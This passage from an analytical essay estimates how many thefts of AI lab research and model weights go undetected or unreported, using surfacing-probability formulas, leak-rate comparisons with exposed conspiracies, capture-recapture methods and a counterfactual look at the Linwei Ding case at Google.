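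According to The Washington Times, an insider told Edouard Harris that a lab security official had dismissed the risk of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. The account is third-hand, but if the official did say this, the reasoning was poor, because a thief has good reason to keep a stolen model private.

Labs have strong reasons to keep current defences and open flaws secret, but much weaker reasons to hide a flaw they have fixed. OpenAI could respond to its former researcher by saying whether the two flaws existed and when it fixed them, which would tell a thief almost nothing.

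## Estimating how many breaches stay hidden

People outside the labs have to estimate the total number of thefts from the public cases and how often thefts become public. If *k* thefts are public and each had a probability *p* of becoming public, the expected total is about *k* ÷ *p*, though *p* is hard to estimate. Two public thefts and a *p* of one in ten would suggest about twenty thefts, eighteen of them hidden.

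### Splitting the surfacing probability

For stolen research, the surfacing probability is roughly *d* × *s*, the chance that the lab detects the theft times the chance that a detected theft becomes public. It helps to split the second number. Let *c* be the chance that the lab announces a theft it has detected, and *l* the chance that some other channel, such as a leak or a prosecution, exposes one it has kept quiet. Then

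*p* = *d* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *l*)

This estimate uses 0.5 for *d*, 0.2 for *c* and 0.1 for *l*, though nobody has measured any of these for AI labs. The value for *d* is a little below 57%, the ceiling for quiet intrusions implied by Mandiant's figures. The value for *c* is probably too high, since no lab in the nine cases compared earlier announced a theft of its own research simply because it had happened. With these values, a lab detects half of all thefts and announces 20% of those. A tenth of the other 80% become public anyway, which adds 8 percentage points. So 28% of detected thefts become public, or 14% of all thefts, and there are about seven thefts for every public one.

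The table shows the number of thefts per public one when each assumption is halved or doubled.

| Assumption changed | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, *d* = 0.5 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Announcement, *c* = 0.2 | 10.5 | 4.3 |
| Exposure by another channel, *l* = 0.1 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| All three | 27.6 | 1.9 |

Detection affects *p* most because it multiplies every other term. But if labs never announce stolen research, *p* is just *d* × *l*, and leaks and prosecutions matter as much as detection. On these assumptions, *p* is then 0.05, so one theft in twenty becomes public.

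Even if *p* were known exactly, the estimate would be very uncertain because there are so few cases. If fourteen thefts each had a 14% chance of surfacing, the most likely number of public cases would be two, but there would be a 12% chance of none and a 12% chance of four or more.

The formula gives no useful estimate for thefts of model weights, because no such theft from any of these labs is publicly confirmed and zero divided by any *p* is zero. The lack of confirmed thefts rules out very little, since several could have happened without any surfacing. If *p* is 0.14, as many as 19 thefts would still have had a better than 5% chance of all staying hidden. If *p* is 0.05, that number rises to 58.

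Using one *p* for different kinds of theft is also risky. Suppose insiders committed ten thefts, half of which surfaced, and outside hackers committed forty, 5% of which surfaced. The public would know of five thefts by insiders and two by hackers. Averaging the surfacing probabilities of those seven cases would give 37% and an estimated total of 19, instead of the true 50. The correct method is to divide the number of public cases in each group by that group's probability (5 ÷ 0.5 plus 2 ÷ 0.05), but that requires knowing the probability for hackers, the group for which public cases provide the least information.

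### What one leak says about the next

The OpenAI intrusion gives a rough estimate of part of *l*. Executives told the whole staff about it in April 2023, and the Times published the story about 1.25 years later. Sam Altman put the headcount at 375 in January 2023, according to the Observer, and it had passed 600 by the end of the year, according to the result of the forecasting question *Will OpenAI have fewer than the following numbers of employees* (RyanBeck, 2023). If 400 people knew, one leak in 400 × 1.25 = 500 person-years is a rate of 0.002 per person per year.

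At that rate, a breach known to ten people would leak once in 50 years on average. The chance of a leak within five years would be about 10%, which is where the assumed value of *l* came from. If 400 people knew, the chance within five years would be 98%. If the rate is right, a company that tells only its security team and a few executives can expect to keep a breach secret for a very long time.

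The headcount is a minor source of error. If 600 people knew throughout, the average wait for a group of ten would be 75 years instead of 50. Counting the Times's two sources as separate leaks would cut it from 50 to 25. Estimating the rate from one event causes much more error. Even if OpenAI's secret were a random draw from all such secrets, the usual 95% range for the average wait would run from about 14 years to almost 2,000.

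The leaked case was not a random draw, because outsiders would not know about the secret if it had not leaked. Suppose nine other breaches had each been known to 400 people for 1.25 years without leaking. The true rate would then be one leak in 5,000 person-years, and ten people could expect to keep a secret for 500 years. Outsiders can't see silent cases, so they can't tell whether to divide by 500 or by 5,000. The number of silent cases is limited, since labs can hardly have held hundreds of all-staff meetings about secret breaches. If we assume at most fifty cases, including the one that leaked, the rate would be at least 0.00004 leaks per person-year, a fiftieth of the original estimate.

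The physicist David Robert Grimes tried a similar calculation for conspiracies in general. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated leak rates from three exposed scandals:

| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee syphilis experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
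| FBI forensics scandal | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

The OpenAI rate is eight times the highest of these and almost 500 times the lowest. Grimes chose large headcounts, such as the agency's entire staff, to get minimum rates. At the lowest rate, a secret known to 400 people would have only a 0.2% chance of leaking within 1.25 years. It is much more plausible that this rate is far too low for an AI lab than that OpenAI was very unlucky.

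Grimes conceded that using only exposed conspiracies might make the rates too high, but thought the cautious headcounts more than offset this. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen disagrees. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), he argues that nobody can know how many conspiracies were never exposed, that three very different scandals cannot establish a general rate, and that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many of its people could have revealed the secret. The last objection is weaker for OpenAI, because its executives told all the employees. The other two apply more strongly, because there is one case instead of three.

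Everyone in these models also has the same chance of talking, and that chance stays the same every year. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, calls the process "memoryless". At OpenAI, the chance of a leak had probably risen by the summer of 2024, because the company had dismissed one critic of its security and was quarrelling publicly with former employees. Ten security engineers who routinely handle confidential incidents may also be less likely to talk than ten employees picked at random, though they would have more to reveal.

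### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

Capture–recapture, the method that Meurs and colleagues used to count Dutch ransomware attacks, does not need an assumed *p*. It infers the total from how much separate lists of cases overlap. For two lists, Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, give the classic formula:

estimated total = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) ÷ cases on both

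Suppose, as an invented example, that reporters had uncovered six thefts from AI labs and prosecutors had uncovered five, with two thefts on both lists. Reporters would have found two-fifths of the prosecuted cases. If they had found the same share of all thefts, their six cases would be two-fifths of the total, which would be fifteen. Nine of those would be known and six hidden.

Governments have used extended versions of this method. The British Home Office, for example, used lists containing 2,744 people to estimate that the country had between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013.

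The lists for AI labs are tiny by comparison. Of the nine cases, the press alone revealed one, the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, and prosecutors revealed two, those of Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan. No case is on both lists, so the formula divides by zero. A version by the statistician Chapman, which Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, describes as a correction for small counts, adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

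(1 + 1) × (2 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) − 1 = 5

This would mean that only two thefts remain hidden, but the estimate barely depends on the true number. Lists this short would fail to overlap 90% of the time if there had been 20 thefts and 99.9% of the time if there had been 2,000, and the formula would give a total of five in both cases. The estimate also depends heavily on how the cases are sorted. Adding Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic to the press list raises the estimated total to eight, while including only convictions on the prosecution list lowers it to three.

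More cases alone would not solve this, because the lists cannot overlap in a useful way. Each case first becomes public only once, so a list of cases that the press broke and a list of cases that prosecutors announced first would have no overlap. If the press list instead contains everything that newspapers covered, it includes all the prosecutions. The estimated total is then 9 × 2 ÷ 2 = 9, which implies that there are no hidden cases. A meaningful overlap would require a record of what reporters and investigators had each discovered independently, including stories still in progress when an indictment appeared, and nobody outside the newsrooms and the FBI could compile that record.

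The two lists would also have to be independent, meaning that being on one makes a case no more or less likely to be on the other. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) describes how this fails in medicine. Death certificates and hospital records both tend to include the more severe cancer cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Clinics that serve different districts have too few patients in common, which makes the estimate too high.

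Both problems seem likely for AI labs. A theft at a famous company attracts both reporters and prosecutors. But prosecutors need a suspect they can name, while a reporter needs only a source, so cases involving insiders will tend to appear on the prosecutors' list and those involving anonymous hackers on the press list. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, and the lists cannot be used to find out because, as Binette and Steorts explain, the observed cases contain no information about the assumption that links them to the unobserved ones.

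Sun and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of a single figure. The analyst must choose limits for how strongly the lists might depend on each other, expressed as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio of 3 means that being on one list triples a case's odds of being on the other. In the invented example, the number of hidden cases is six times this ratio. If the ratio is between one-third and 3, there are between two and eighteen hidden cases and between eleven and twenty-seven in total.

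A bad estimate can look nearly as precise as a good one. Theodoro tested a three-list version on computer logs for which the true total was known. When records were missing at random, the 95% ranges contained the true total about 95% of the time. When the logs were also missing an extra fifth of the actions that one log could not record, the ranges were barely wider but contained the true total only 19% of the time. Thefts from labs could easily have the same pattern, since prosecutors cannot charge anyone for a breach with no identifiable suspect, and few employees may ever hear about such a breach.

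Adding a public database of AI incidents as a third list would not help much, because it would largely repeat the press list. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that such databases rely on media coverage and miss unreported incidents.

### What would have kept Ding's theft unknown

A single well-documented case can't show how often breaches stay hidden, but it can show how many things had to go right for the public to find out. The U.S. Department of Justice indictment dates nearly every step, so we can change one at a time and judge what would probably have happened. The table lists these judgments.

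| Single change | Would Google have found the main theft? | Would the public have heard of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells Google about the Beijing pitch | Probably not before Ding left | Probably not |
| Google keeps its logs for only 90 days | Perhaps, if the FBI found the files | Doubtful |
| Google settles with Ding and does not call the FBI | Yes | Probably not |
| Ding flies to Beijing on 27 December, not 7 January | Yes | Uncertain |
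| Ding never makes the upload of 2 December | Probably, because of the tip | Probably |
| Ding really deletes his copies on 8 December | Yes, from the network logs | Probably, but the evidence is weaker |
| Ding does not leave his badge with a colleague | Yes | Yes |

Any one of the first three changes would probably have been enough to keep the theft from the public. The tip about the pitch was the least certain of these steps, because it depended on someone unknown to Google's security team noticing the event and reporting it. If Google had kept only 90 days of logs, its search on 29 December 2023 would have reached back only to 30 September, and Ding had made the last of his main uploads on 2 May. Google would have known only about the December files, which Ding had told the investigator he wanted as evidence of his work.

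If Ding had taken an earlier flight, Google would still have found out about the theft, but the public might not have. Prosecutors sometimes charge people they cannot arrest, so an indictment might still have outlined how he copied the files. Without an arrest, however, there would have been no trial, and Google's staff would not have testified about why their software missed the copying.

The upload of 2 December mattered less than it might seem. It led to the first investigation, but that closed without finding the main theft, and the tip would have given Google good reason to search the logs even without that investigation.

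If a tip, logs that go back far enough, and a call from the company to the police each have an even chance in similar cases, and all three are needed and independent, one theft in eight becomes public. That is close to the 14% from the formula, but only by a coincidence of round numbers. The calculation does show that requiring a few ordinary conditions, each as likely as not, can keep most cases hidden.

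The table probably exaggerates how close the theft came to staying secret forever, because any discovery looks lucky if one lists enough things that had to happen first. Google also missed several earlier chances, including the badge mismatch and the video that Ding uploaded from his work computer. Another chance might have come after he left, for example if a former colleague had seen Zhisuan's publicity. But a discovery in 2025 would have come long after Ding had reached Beijing with the files.

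### Whether the gravest thefts come out

People who doubt that many serious thefts stay hidden tend to argue that somebody would have talked. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calls this the argument from loose lips. A big secret needs many people to keep it, and any of them might reveal it out of conscience, by mistake or for a book deal. Reporters and investigators are also looking for such secrets. More people would know about a serious theft at an AI lab than about a minor one, including outside investigators, lawyers, directors and government officials.

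The theft of a leading model by a foreign government would also be more tempting to reveal, because a source who could prove it would have a far better story than one with evidence of some copied forum posts. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members can gain a lot and lose little by exposing it, and adds that these gains and losses change over time. OpenAI stopped threatening the shares of departing critics in May 2024, and the Times published its story less than two months later. Talking had certainly become less risky by then, but there is no public evidence that this led to the story, and the sources may have been current employees.

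The opposing view is that the most serious thefts are the best hidden. Skilled thieves leave fewer traces, and a lab that has lost its best model has more to fear from publicity than one that has lost some chat messages. It would probably tell fewer people, and those people would face worse consequences for leaking. Hagen points out that nobody can give examples of secrets that have been kept, however many there are, so the familiar list of exposed scandals proves little. Ross also concedes that the argument from loose lips does not rule out small conspiracies and that most versions of it fail for recent ones, which makes it weak evidence against a theft that only ten people have known about since last spring.

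Each side is probably right about a different part of the formula. Compare the ordinary theft assumed earlier with a grave one by a foreign intelligence service:

| Assumed values | Ordinary theft | Grave theft |
|---|---|---|
| Lab detects it, *d* | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Lab announces it, *c* | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Another channel exposes it, *l* | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Becomes public if detected | 28% | 52.5% |
| Becomes public overall, *p* | 14% | 10.5% |

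The grave theft is nearly twice as likely to become public once the lab knows about it, but slightly less likely overall. Even if *l* were 1, meaning every detected theft eventually became public, *p* could not exceed 0.2, because employees can't leak a theft they don't know about. The thieves would know, but they would be few, abroad and trained to keep secrets.

The argument that employees would talk is fairly persuasive for a disaster that hundreds of them have heard about, but it barely applies to a theft that the lab missed. The second view seems stronger for thefts by capable states. The direct evidence is thin, but it also supports that view. Amir and colleagues found that the attacks companies withheld were slightly more severe than those they announced, and Law360 reported that the judge in the case of the only AI lab insider convicted so far called his theft "feeble".

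A leak also doesn't always expose a secret. Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions that never became accepted fact because nobody could tell whether to believe them. Anonymous insiders told Gladstone AI that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, which may be another example. If the insiders were right, the thefts have already been leaked, but the public still doesn't know they happened.

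It is little comfort if serious thefts eventually become public. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, notes that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed. A stolen training method is most valuable for the first year or two, before rivals find something better, so revealing the theft after five years would have little practical use.

### What counts as one event

All these totals depend on which cases *k* includes. The table applies the same assumed surfacing probability of 0.14 to four ways of counting the known cases.

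| What counts | Public cases | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| Every case in the earlier comparison | 9 | 64 |
| A hostile person takes a lab's own information, including unproven accusations | 4 | 29 |
| The same, without the unproven accusations | 2 | 14 |
| Theft of model weights | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the least sensible because it includes a failed attack and two break-ins by invited researchers, who nearly always publish what they find. Dividing these three events by 0.14 adds hidden events that almost certainly never happened.

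Even one theft can be counted in several ways. The US Department of Justice charged Ding with seven thefts, one for each category of trade secret. Counting these separately would raise the total implied by his case alone from 7 to 50. The judge refused to treat the December 2023 download as a new theft. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, has the same difficulty. It gives a malware campaign one record, however many victims there were, and warns against using its counts to estimate how often incidents occur.

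A very broad definition of a breach would make the number of hidden events enormous and nearly meaningless. Google recorded six million file transfers each day. If one in a million put a confidential document somewhere it should not be, which is purely an assumption, Google alone would have about 2,200 events a year. Hardly any would ever become public, and most would probably involve someone who wanted to finish work at home.
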